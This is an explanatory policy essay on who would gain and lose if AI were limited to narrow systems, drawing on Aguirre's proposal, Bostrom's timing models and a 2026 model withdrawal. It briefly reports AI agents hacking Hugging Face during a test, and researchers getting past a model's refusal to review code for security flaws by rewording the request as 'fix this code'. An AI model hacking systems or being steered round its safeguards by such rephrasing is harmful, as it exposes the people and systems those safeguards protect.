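# Who loses and who gains if AI is limited to narrow systems

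## What a narrow-only policy is and whom it affects

A narrow-only policy is a rule that permits artificial intelligence (AI) built for particular tasks and forbids, caps or postpones AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people or better. Its supporters mostly want to lower catastrophe risk, the probability that AI kills most or all people or permanently ends human control. Under such a rule, some of what general AI could have supplied, above all new medicine, would come later or never. The people who lose those benefits may not be the people the rule protects. An eighty-year-old man with heart failure has little to gain from a safer world in 2060 and perhaps a great deal to lose from a slower search for treatments. A five-year-old child may well gain more from the added safety than they lose from the delay.

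### Narrow systems, general assistants and general AI

An ordinary computer program follows instructions that somebody wrote, whereas an AI system learns a task from data. A training process adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's output scores well on the measures its developers chose. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, bases his case for limiting AI on this difference. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) sorts AI systems by how wide a range of tasks they can take on.

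A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks, and its developers must retrain it before it can do anything else. The usual example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins very well but is useless for anything else. Such a system can still surprise its makers, but only within its own field. Aguirre notes that a top chess program plays moves no human could foresee, but it can only play chess.

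General assistants are today's chatbots and agents, such as Anthropic's Claude. They write code, analyse images and reason through questions on almost any subject, and they can do many tasks nobody deliberately trained them for.

For the purposes of this policy, general AI means AI that can do most kinds of mental work at or above human level and can act on its own over long tasks. Aguirre gives the example of a research hospital. One system would read all the incoming patient data, keep up with every new medical paper, suggest diagnoses, design treatments, manage the clinical trials and draw up the staff rota. It would do each of these at least as well as the hospital's best specialists, and could do them for several hospitals at once. He adds that a crime syndicate could use the same system. He also warns that his categories mark points on a continuous scale. The effects of a law would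 therefore depend heavily on where it draws the line.

### Aguirre's proposal

Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to act independently, as a self-driving car or a trading bot does. Generality is breadth of scope and the ability to pick up new tasks. Intelligence, which could also be called capability, is competence at mental work. AlphaFold has a lot of intelligence but no generality, and a self-driving car has autonomy within one narrow job. People have all three properties, which is why, on Aguirre's account, a machine with all three could replace them entirely.

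Keep the Future Human's *We must not build AI to replace humans*, the front page of the essay's website, gives a short form of the rule, which is that developers must not build systems that combine high levels of all three "until we can guarantee they are secure". That reads like a ban, but the detailed scheme in the essay's *Appendixes* is more graduated.

| System | Before training | Before release |
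|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe), depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove |
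| Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ban sets the caps in the last row at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it, until countries jointly agree to lift them. Aguirre put the training of leading models in early 2025 at between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, so the training cap left room for growth by a factor of ten to a hundred. He chose to cap computation because inspectors can count it and only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* adds a financial deterrent by making developers of systems strong in all three properties liable for any harm the systems cause, even if no one was careless. In some cases, executives would also face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this stricter liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably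 controllable. The same chapter leaves open the possibility that humanity will later choose to build controllable general AI.

Aguirre's scheme is looser than a strictly narrow-only policy. The "Tool AI" he wants to keep includes narrow systems, but also general "oracles" that answer questions without acting, and even general systems at human level. His claims about how little the world would lose refer to this looser scheme, and the world would lose more under a rule that allowed only systems like AlphaFold. Policymakers could also write rules between the two. His later statements lean somewhat further towards single-purpose tools. The show notes to *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode of May 2026, describe him as arguing for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control. In *Statement*, issued during the UN General Assembly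 that September, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

When Aguirre published his essay in March 2025, he could name no example of full general AI. His nearest example of an expert-level system was "possibly" one OpenAI model with extra tools, mainly in mathematics, programming and some of the hard sciences. As of December 2026, the best public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, which hold still stronger models that they have not released. More than a billion people use AI. Control has not kept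 pace. According to the page that carries Aguirre's statement, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and a UN-backed scientific panel then warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Today's best agents probably count as strong in all three of Aguirre's properties, which would put them in the row of his table that requires official approval before training starts. A limit on general AI would have mainly affected future systems in 2025, but now, depending on its wording, it could also take away tools that people use every day.

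### "(Almost) everything", and the cost that Aguirre admits

In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants" and that "we may lose surprisingly little". He says people have barely begun to use the systems that exist, and that many of the most capable ones, in speech, images and scientific prediction, are narrow and need far less computing power than he would forbid. He also argues that nuclear physics does not need an AI nuclear physicist because there are human ones, and that biologists and chemists with powerful tools will use them "to enormous gain".

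The last of these reasons is the most important and also the easiest to doubt. It assumes that researchers mainly lack instruments. If medicine instead lacks researchers, or hours of skilled attention, then a system that can do the researcher's own work adds something that no instrument can. The main shortage may well differ from one disease to the next.

Aguirre accepts that a narrow-only policy would delay immortality and the cure for all diseases, and writes, "This is a real cost." Some of his allies go further. In an endorsement on the Keep the Future Human site, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that "we can get those enormous benefits without creating artificial general intelligence". He does not qualify the
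claim with "almost" or mention a delay.

Aguirre admits this drawback and makes two replies. The first is that the most promising health innovations would be of little use if AI led to global conflict or the collapse of society. That is true, but the strength of the reply depends on how likely such an outcome is and how much the policy would reduce that likelihood. Two people who accept the reply could still disagree about the policy if one puts the risk at one in a thousand and the other at one in five.

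His second reply is that waiting and rushing are not symmetrical. Humanity can wait until it knows how to build general AI safely, and then "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", whereas a rushed attempt might end everything. This is a strong argument for humanity as a single long-lived body, but it is weaker for individuals, because everyone who dies during the wait is an exception to "almost everyone". These people are disproportionately old or ill, and many live in places where people die young. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how long a wait serves the interests of people now alive. Aguirre makes no such calculation in his essay, and he doesn't say who the exceptions are or how many there are.

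### Why count by groups

A distributional analysis is a way to find out who gains and who loses under a policy. In its simplest form, it is a table with a row for each group of people and columns for that group's gains and losses. It supplements the more familiar cost-benefit analysis, which subtracts total losses from total gains to produce a single figure.

Official guidance in the UK and the United States already asks for both a policy's net value and how its costs and benefits are distributed. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its official guidance on appraising policies and regulations, tells officials to calculate the net value of each option to society, but says that the UK does not choose projects solely by their ratio of benefits to costs. Officials must also consider how the costs and benefits fall on different social groups and places, and include this in the summary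 table for ministers. In the United States, Circular A-4 of 2003 directs agencies to describe separately how benefits and costs fall on groups of particular concern. Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost benefit analysis guidelines correctly focuses on accounting* says that agencies rarely do so in any meaningful way. A 2023 revision expanded the guidance on distribution, but the government rescinded it in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 text.

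McKenney explains in *Updating Circular A-4* that the extra work is needed because it matters who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens, as well as how large the total is. An invented example can show this using life-years, where one life-year is one year of life for one person. (A quality-adjusted life-year also accounts for how good the year is, so a year in severe pain counts for less than a year in good health.) Suppose a policy gives one extra life-year to each of ninety people and takes eight life-years from each of ten others. The gains are 90 and the losses are 80, so the policy passes with a total of +10, even though ten people have lost eight years each.

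Prioritarian weighting, one approach to deciding whether the policy should pass, gives more weight to gains and losses for people who are worse off. If the ten losers are the worse-off people in the example and each of their life-years counts one and a half times, the losses come to 120 and the total becomes −30. Any weight above 1.125 (90 divided by 80) makes the total negative and changes the answer from yes to no. The UK government calls this kind of threshold a switching value and asks officials to calculate it for their key assumptions. The method suits a narrow-only policy well because nobody can measure by how many percentage points the policy would lower catastrophe risk, but one can calculate how large that reduction would have to be for a given group to come out ahead.

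### The groups

Most of the gains and losses from a narrow-only policy would fall on seven groups. The table lists the kinds each group might expect, but the amounts are still to be filled in.

| Group | Possible loss | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| The sick | Treatments that arrive too late for them | Lower catastrophe risk over the years they have left |
| The old | Slower progress against ageing and its diseases | The same, over fewer years |
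| People in poor countries | Cheap expert advice where doctors and teachers are scarce | Lower risk from systems that other countries build |
| Workers | Cheaper goods and services, higher output | Jobs and bargaining power that last longer |
| AI firms and investors | Income from automating work of every kind | A larger market for narrow tools |
| The young | Later cures, though many would live to see them | Lower risk over the longest remaining lives |
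| Future generations | A slower start | The chance to exist at all |

Some of these entries are not clear-cut. If governments stop general AI, Aguirre expects AI agents to replace far fewer jobs outright, but he still thinks AI will probably displace a huge amount of labour over a period of years, so workers would be only partly protected. He also expects tool-making to remain an enormous industry. That would reduce the loss to firms but hardly remove it, because the prize he describes is a significant share of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year.

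The rows also overlap. A seventy-year-old woman with cancer who lives in Lagos on her son's call-centre wages belongs to three rows, and her son belongs to a fourth. An American teacher may own shares in AI companies through a pension fund without knowing it. Adding up the rows would therefore count some people more than once. The rows show where losses are concentrated, but a total has to count each person once.

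Analysts can leave two of the groups out of the table before estimating any effects. The UK government defines social value as value to UK residents, so a British appraisal that followed this definition would give no weight to a patient in Malawi. Future generations are even easier to leave out. During the 2023 revision, LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, urged the US government to include them as a group in every distributional analysis, arguing that they have no formal representation and will live with a regulation's costs for longer than anyone else.

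Philosophers disagree about whether future people belong in the table. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, count in the decision. A catastrophe that prevents someone from ever being born would therefore not wrong or harm that person, and the largest entry in the last row disappears. On views that do count possible people, that entry may outweigh all the others combined. Better data about AI will not settle this disagreement, so it makes sense to keep future generations in a separate row that readers can include or leave out.

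### The order of the work

Each estimate in the table depends on the ones before it. An analyst must first define exactly what the rule forbids and what would happen without it. The analyst then separates the benefits of AI that narrow systems can supply anyway from those the policy would prevent or delay, because only the second kind count as forgone benefits. The analyst can then estimate the losses from delay to the sick and the old, compare narrow tools with general assistants in poor countries, and work out how workers would be affected. After that, the analyst estimates each group's gains from a lower risk of catastrophe, treating the size of the reduction as a variable.

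Only then can we address the moral questions of how to weigh one group's losses against another's gains, and whether a patient whom doctors can name has a stronger claim than a future victim nobody can identify. The last questions are the practical ones of whether a legislature could pass such a rule and keep it in force despite opposition from those who would lose by it, and what compensation the losers could receive.

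## Fixing the rule and the alternative it is compared with

People who want "no general AI" can have very different rules in mind, and who loses depends on the rule. Some may want Claude and ChatGPT taken off the market, while others only want companies to stop before they build anything stronger.

| Version of the rule | Who loses something already in use | Who loses only a prospect |
|---|---|---|
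| (a) General assistants are withdrawn | Their users, firms that have built products on them, and the AI companies that sell them | Everyone whom stronger AI would have helped |
| (b) Today's assistants stay, and nobody may build anything more capable | At first, almost nobody outside the AI companies | Patients waiting for cures that today's systems cannot find, and investors who paid for growth |
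| (c) General AI is postponed for a fixed number of years | Nobody, unless today's best agents already count as general AI | People who die during the wait lose the benefit for good, and everyone else gets it late |

Version (a), which bans today's assistants, has the most visible losers. A programmer who hands routine coding to an agent, or a shopkeeper who uses a chatbot to write to suppliers in a second language, would notice the loss the same day. They would also lose any benefits of stronger systems, since a legislature that banned today's assistants would be unlikely to allow better ones.

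Version (b) depends heavily on its date. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so people would have kept it under a freeze on 10 June but never had it under a freeze on 8 June. The drafters would also have to decide what to do about the stronger models that the leading companies hold but have not released. A ban on building more capable models would leave these in place, whereas a ban on releasing them would keep them from the public. Unless developers may also retrain a frozen model on new facts, one trained on the medicine of 2026 will give poor medical advice in 2036.

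Under version (c), assistants could keep improving up to the legal threshold, so the interim loss would be smaller than under a freeze. But if the threshold is below the level of today's best agents, users would lose access to those agents at the start of the postponement.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

That June, the US government unintentionally ran something like a small trial of withdrawal. Anthropic had released its newest model in two versions, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*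 (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

Who lost access depended on how the order was worded and how companies could comply with it. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost the models too. *Total Recall*, a commentary from the business research firm Forrester, points out that a company able to verify citizenship could have kept serving Americans. The order also named particular models, so some of the roughly 200 organisations that had an older preview of Mythos kept it, as The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* describes. Cisco and the security consultancy Dragos confirmed that they still had the preview, while the EU's cybersecurity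 agency lost its access, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

Some groups also waited longer than others to regain access. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a set of US users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts this set at over 100 companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries had obtained Mythos through Anthropic's security programme. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners in the US and abroad. Fable 5 came back slightly worse, because a new safety filter blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

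Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that about 100 security professionals protested that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". It is hard to say how much defenders lost. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. That undercuts the reason for the order, but it also suggests that defenders who had only Fable 5 lost little on this sort of task. Those with Mythos 5 probably lost more, since Anthropic rates it above every other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

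Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies that the government had approved. The public got access on 9 July. Nobody lost a tool they were using, but everyone outside the approved companies waited thirteen days, which makes this delay a small-scale example of version (c). OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders. A White House official insisted, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that "no such permission is required or granted".

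Users mostly turned to familiar models. The Next Web reported that developers who had been trying out Fable 5 went back to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that use of Chinese models more than doubled between the end of May and the end of June on OpenRouter, a service that lets its users, mostly engineers, switch between more than 400 models. Price may explain some of that increase. The Chinese models cost as little as a twentieth as much as Anthropic's latest, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange and the only large switcher whose reasons the article gives, was cutting its bills.

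The market shares weaken the story further. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unofficial tally of OpenRouter traffic, shows Anthropic falling from 20.7% to 17.6% in two weeks while GLM, a model family from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose to 6.7%. It concludes that GLM took Anthropic's share. But GLM probably took much of its traffic from other Chinese models, because the paper's own figures for all the Chinese suppliers it lists add up to about 67% of traffic in the first week of June and 66% in the last. OpenRouter's customers are also clearly not typical AI users, since OpenAI had under 5% of traffic throughout.

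The episode provides very little evidence about version (a). Forrester thought a substantial impact on businesses unlikely, because most had built nothing important on models that were three days old. Users also had good substitutes in other general assistants, which version (a) would ban as well. Removing the newest model but leaving its predecessors is closer to imposing version (b) three days late. Nineteen days is also far too short to show any effect on wages or medical research, and people who expect a tool back next month don't retrain or rebuild their business to work without it.

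### A general model locked into one use

Suppose a company builds a clinical checker from a general chatbot model, like one that clinics in Kenya have tried. The checker reads a clinician's notes and flags possible mistakes, but the clinician cannot ask it to write a poem or book a flight. To the clinic it is a narrow system, but the model inside could do thousands of other jobs. Unlike AlphaFold, it would not need retraining to do them, only new instructions and a new interface.

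A regulator could classify it by the product or by the underlying model, and the three versions then come out as follows.

| Version | Classified by product | Classified by underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Withdrawal | The checker stays, so somebody must keep running a general model | The checker goes, and clinics lose a tool they use |
| (b) Freeze | The checker stays, and could move to a stronger model if the law exempts locked products | The checker stays, but only on a model that existed at the freeze |
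| (c) Postponement | The checker stays, whatever model is inside | The checker stays if its model is below the threshold, and otherwise waits |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raised the same problem, since they were one model with different safeguards. Anthropic treated them as two products with different risks, but the government restricted both after the Amazon researchers bypassed one of Fable's safeguards. Stan reports that when the model refused to review code for security issues, the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead. Anthropic's new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but the company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques.

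A clinical checker could have a tighter lock, because it needs to accept only patient notes and return only warnings. That would address misuse by people at the clinic, but not misuse by the company that holds the unlocked model or a thief who copies it, or bad behaviour by the model itself during training or testing. These last cases matter more for a policy meant to lower catastrophe risk, which favours classifying systems by their underlying model.

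Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes a looser scheme. Besides question-answering "oracles", it allows composite systems whose parts people can monitor, provided no single part comes close to general AI. It also calls for people to keep making the key decisions, and a checker that only advises a clinician easily meets that condition. A checker built on an older chatbot would probably be allowed, but one built on a frontier agent of late 2026 might not.

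Developers might get around the restriction through distillation, which uses the general model's answers to train a small model that can only check clinical notes. The small model would count as narrow under all three versions. But someone has to run the general model first, so version (a) would end the supply of new checkers made this way. An analyst should therefore classify products by their underlying model in the main estimate, then report how much smaller the losses become if the law exempts locked products. For clinics that already use such a checker, that exemption could matter more than anything else in the law.

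### Compared with what?

To estimate what people would lose under a rule, one has to specify what would happen without it. Companies might build and release general AI as fast as they can, or they might build it under ordinary safety rules, with testing, reporting and some delayed releases. Progress might also stall for lack of money, electricity or ideas, in which case the rule would forbid something that was not coming soon.

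An example in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) shows how much depends on this choice. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. After a successful launch of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch today has a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years whenever *x* is below about 97%.

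The 97% comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it applies to a permanent ban. People who quote it against a ten-year postponement are using the wrong comparison. In Bostrom's model, people die at a constant rate of one in forty per year, so about 22% of those alive today would die within ten years. If the wait removed all the danger, an assumption that favors waiting, the average person could expect to live about 1,099 more years. Launching today would then be better only if its risk were below about 21%.

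The answer also depends on what we assume would happen without the rule. The next table shows what a person loses on average if the law forbids general AI until year ten, still using Bostrom's numbers and assuming for simplicity that every launch goes well.

| Without the rule, general AI arrives | Average loss per person |
|---|---|
| At once | 301 years |
| After four years of testing and licensing | 171 years |
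| In ten years or later | None |

An analyst who assumes unrestricted development when the real alternative is four years of safety work overstates the loss by about three quarters. That ratio doesn't depend on the extravagant figure of 1,400 years. If successful AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the first two losses would shrink to 4.4 and 2.5 years, but the overstatement would be the same. The absolute numbers are less reliable. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is roughly 8% of the world's population over ten years, well short of 22%, because most people alive today are not yet old. In his later models, Bostrom drops the now-or-never choice and measures delay against a default arrival date 0, 5, 10 or 20 years away.

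The same mistake can inflate the gain. Suppose catastrophe risk is 20% with unrestricted development, 12% under ordinary safety rules and 5% under a narrow-only policy. The policy cuts risk by 15 percentage points compared with unrestricted development, but by only 7 compared with ordinary rules, which would have removed the other 8 anyway.

For the United States at the end of 2026, ordinary safety rules are the most realistic main comparison. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government testing before release, Anthropic has promised officials early access to its strongest models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington while the government tested GPT-5.6. Nobody knows how strict these arrangements will become, so the four years in the table could as easily be one or eight. Unrestricted development and a stall are still worth calculating as outer limits, although a stall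 looks unlikely after the past year's progress. An analyst has to use the same comparison for losses and gains, because measuring lost cures against a stall and added safety against an unrestricted race would make the policy seem to have no downside.

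## Sorting AI's benefits into those kept and those lost

With the rule and the comparison settled, an analyst can take AI's benefits one at a time and ask four questions about each.

1. Did a narrow system produce it? If so, people keep it under every version of the rule.
2. If a general system produced it, could a narrow one have done so? A tool that somebody has built is better evidence here than one that somebody has imagined.
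3. How much later would it arrive under the rule? Measured against ordinary safety rules, a treatment due in 2035 that slips to 2038 is three years late, however long patients have already waited.
4. Who receives it? The first users are often not the people who finally gain. A biologist may use a protein prediction this week, while a patient waits fifteen years for the medicine.

It helps to ask the first two questions about both the current product and its likely successor, because a rule may not affect today's weather model but can still slow development of the next one.

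### Protein shapes, hurricanes and driverless cars

AlphaFold is the standard example of a narrow system, so its benefits clearly belong among those kept. It predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, whereas finding the shape in the laboratory often took a year or more. Anyone can look up its predictions for more than 200 million proteins free of charge. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold*, their own account of the system's first five years, count over 3 million users in more than 190 countries, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries. They also cite an outside analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new protein structures from experiments. Productive laboratories may adopt new tools sooner, however, so AlphaFold may not account for the whole difference. Researchers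 benefit directly, while patients benefit only when a prediction leads to a treatment. Most of the published work still comes from rich countries and China.

Hurricane forecasts also pass the first question. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* that August, describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. On the cyclones of 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that in live use, over the season up to 6 September, the model's storm tracks beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by up to 30% at five days, but it only kept pace on storm strength. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that in October the model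 had Hurricane Isaias heading for the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models pointed towards Louisiana.

In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Ferran Alet, who leads Google DeepMind's cyclone work, explains that the company also uses this cyclone model to forecast everyday weather. A law that allowed each system only one task might unintentionally prohibit it. Google DeepMind has also published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so forecasters anywhere can run their own copy. People in a storm's path benefit, such as the Jamaicans who had advance warning of Hurricane Melissa in 2025. An extra day of warning helps most where people have a safe place to go and a way to get there.

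A Waymo taxi acts on its own, but it only drives. Waymo calculates that by the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

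Driverless cars benefit road users in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, including pedestrians and cyclists who have never ridden in a Waymo, though taxi drivers may well lose. Over the period of the IIHS study, people drove 222 billion miles in the same places as Waymo's cars, or about 4,400 miles for every driverless mile. A lack of general AI is not what keeps driverless cars from preventing more injuries. Narrow systems can also provide monsoon forecasts and tuberculosis screening.

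### A medicine still in trials

AI's benefits in medicine are harder to sort because so few have reached patients. As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. One of the most advanced candidates is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used one AI system to choose a protein to target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. Ren and colleagues report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they went from target to candidate drug in roughly 18 months. Insilico puts the usual time for this early stage at two and a half to four years.

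In a mid-stage trial, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those on 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average at the end than at the start, while the placebo group lost 20. The result is promising, but the patients were split among four groups, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. In September 2026 doctors gave the first dose in a larger trial, which will treat about 320 patients for a year each. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

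Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is further ahead, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. In its two large trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation. BioSpace describes it as designed with AI, but Nimbus's head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Neither method needed general AI, so the drug belongs among the benefits kept whether or not it is called an AI drug.

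Other candidates have failed, including a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI, which never got past an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Bilodeau adds that AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in the first phase of testing, but that this advantage might not hold later.

Rentosertib therefore counts as a benefit kept, if it works. Patients in China would probably get it first, and many people who have the disease today will die before they can get it, with or without a narrow-only policy.

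### What general agents and assistants supply

General agents solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so the answer to the first question is no for mathematics. A narrow system might still have done some of this work. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts learning to play chess with learning to drive. AlphaZero mastered games in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Mathematics is more like chess, because a computer can check a formal proof, so developers could train a system only to prove theorems. It might trail general agents by years, particularly in choosing which ideas to pursue. But mathematicians benefit first, and practical uses usually come much later, so giving up general AI's advantage in mathematics would add rather little to the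 near-term losses.

Everyday advice, by contrast, is unspectacular and hard to replace. Suppose a tenant has mould in her flat, her son's asthma is getting worse, and her landlord is threatening to evict her for withholding rent. She can put the whole problem to a general assistant in one message. Separate narrow tools could cover tenancy law, asthma and letter-writing, but she would have to know which ones to ask and how their answers fit together. Much of the assistant's value to her is its breadth, which a narrow system lacks by definition. Tutoring raises a similar difficulty. The tenant would lose this help under a withdrawal, though not under a freeze.

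The number of users is a poor guide to how much people would lose. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a lot since then, but the loss still depends on what each user would do without it. People who can call a lawyer and a doctor would lose some convenience, while those who can't may lose the only advice they would have had.

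The benefits of AI in software are also hard to sort. A program can do almost anything a computer can do, including train another AI system, so a system trained only to program may not be a narrow substitute for a general agent. A legislature that licensed all coding tools as narrow could allow much of what it meant to forbid. If it refused to license the strongest ones, new software would arrive later and cost more, whatever the effect on programmers' jobs. Programs that agents have already written would keep running. Software companies receive the benefit of faster, cheaper development first, and it then spreads in small amounts to nearly everyone who buys from them or from their customers.

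### A century of biology in a decade

All these cases start from things AI has already done, but the largest potential loss is in treatments that nobody has discovered. The best-known forecast of those is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. Amodei predicted that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Amodei's company sells AI, and the 5 to 10 years begin only when AI amounts to what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". According to Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!*, which sharply criticizes Amodei's haste, Amodei expects that perhaps as soon as late 2026, or maybe a few years later.

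AI has since come much closer to that description in mathematics and programming. It has achieved less in medicine, where the FDA has yet to approve an AI-discovered drug. The closest example of a compressed decade is in weather forecasting, where Google DeepMind says the extra day of hurricane warning from its narrow system equals about ten years of progress at the pace of the past two decades. Forecasters can check every prediction within days, without needing volunteers for experiments. It is too early to call Amodei's forecast wrong, because the five to ten years, as he defined them, may barely have begun.

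Clinical trials are the main reason to doubt it. The tracker takes these typical figures from the FDA:

| Phase | People | Time | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2: does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3: does it work better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

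Bilodeau says developing a drug takes up to 15 years. The early stage that Insilico shortened normally takes up to four of those years. If AI eliminated that stage, 11 years would remain, and the process would be about 1.4 times as fast. Even the low end of Amodei's range, five times normal speed, would mean finishing the whole process in three years.

General AI could also improve the trials themselves. Multiplying the three rates shows that only 6 or 7 in every 100 drugs that enter human testing get through all the phases. If better choices raised each rate to 80%, about 51 would get through, eight times as many. This wouldn't make any of the drugs arrive sooner, but patients would have far more of them. Stronger drugs would help too, since a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. Good planning could also shorten trials. Each patient in the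 rentosertib trial takes the pill for one year, but the results are expected three years after the first dose. Much of the other two years is presumably spent recruiting patients at 47 hospitals.

But nobody can observe a year of side effects in less than a year. Large trials also need many volunteers. Zasocitinib's two trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 patients across 21 countries, according to AJMC (2025). The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that the social burden of experimenting on people sets hard limits on how fast AI can produce this kind of knowledge. To show why simulation may not be enough, it cites a sepsis-prediction tool made by the health-software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

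So Amodei may be right about the number of new treatments but wrong about when they will arrive. The timing depends largely on how often one advance has to wait for human results from the one before. Researchers can test a hundred unrelated drugs at the same time. But if a treatment for ageing needs five rounds of trials, each lasting six years and building on patient results from the previous round, the trials alone will take thirty years, however good the work between rounds is.

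After approval, somebody still has to manufacture the drug, pay for it and get it to clinics. General AI might well help with factory design and supply routes, but factories would still need materials, and nurses would still have to be where the patients are. According to the same essay, electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, partly because owners had to redesign their factories to take advantage of it. The essay also judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest, which agents have since made outdated, but medicine differs from software in needing bodies, buildings and deliveries.

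Clinical trials don't shorten the delay caused by a narrow-only policy, because patients have to wait for trials either way. Suppose general AI would arrive in year 4 under ordinary safety rules and in year 10 under a narrow-only policy. Suppose also that it finds a treatment at once in both cases, and that trials and production take seven more years. Patients then get the treatment in year 11 or year 17, a delay of six years. The trials do affect who loses. Somebody with five years to live would miss the treatment in either case, so the losers are people who would have been alive to receive it in year 11, many of whom are not ill yet.

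### When narrow tools depend on general ones

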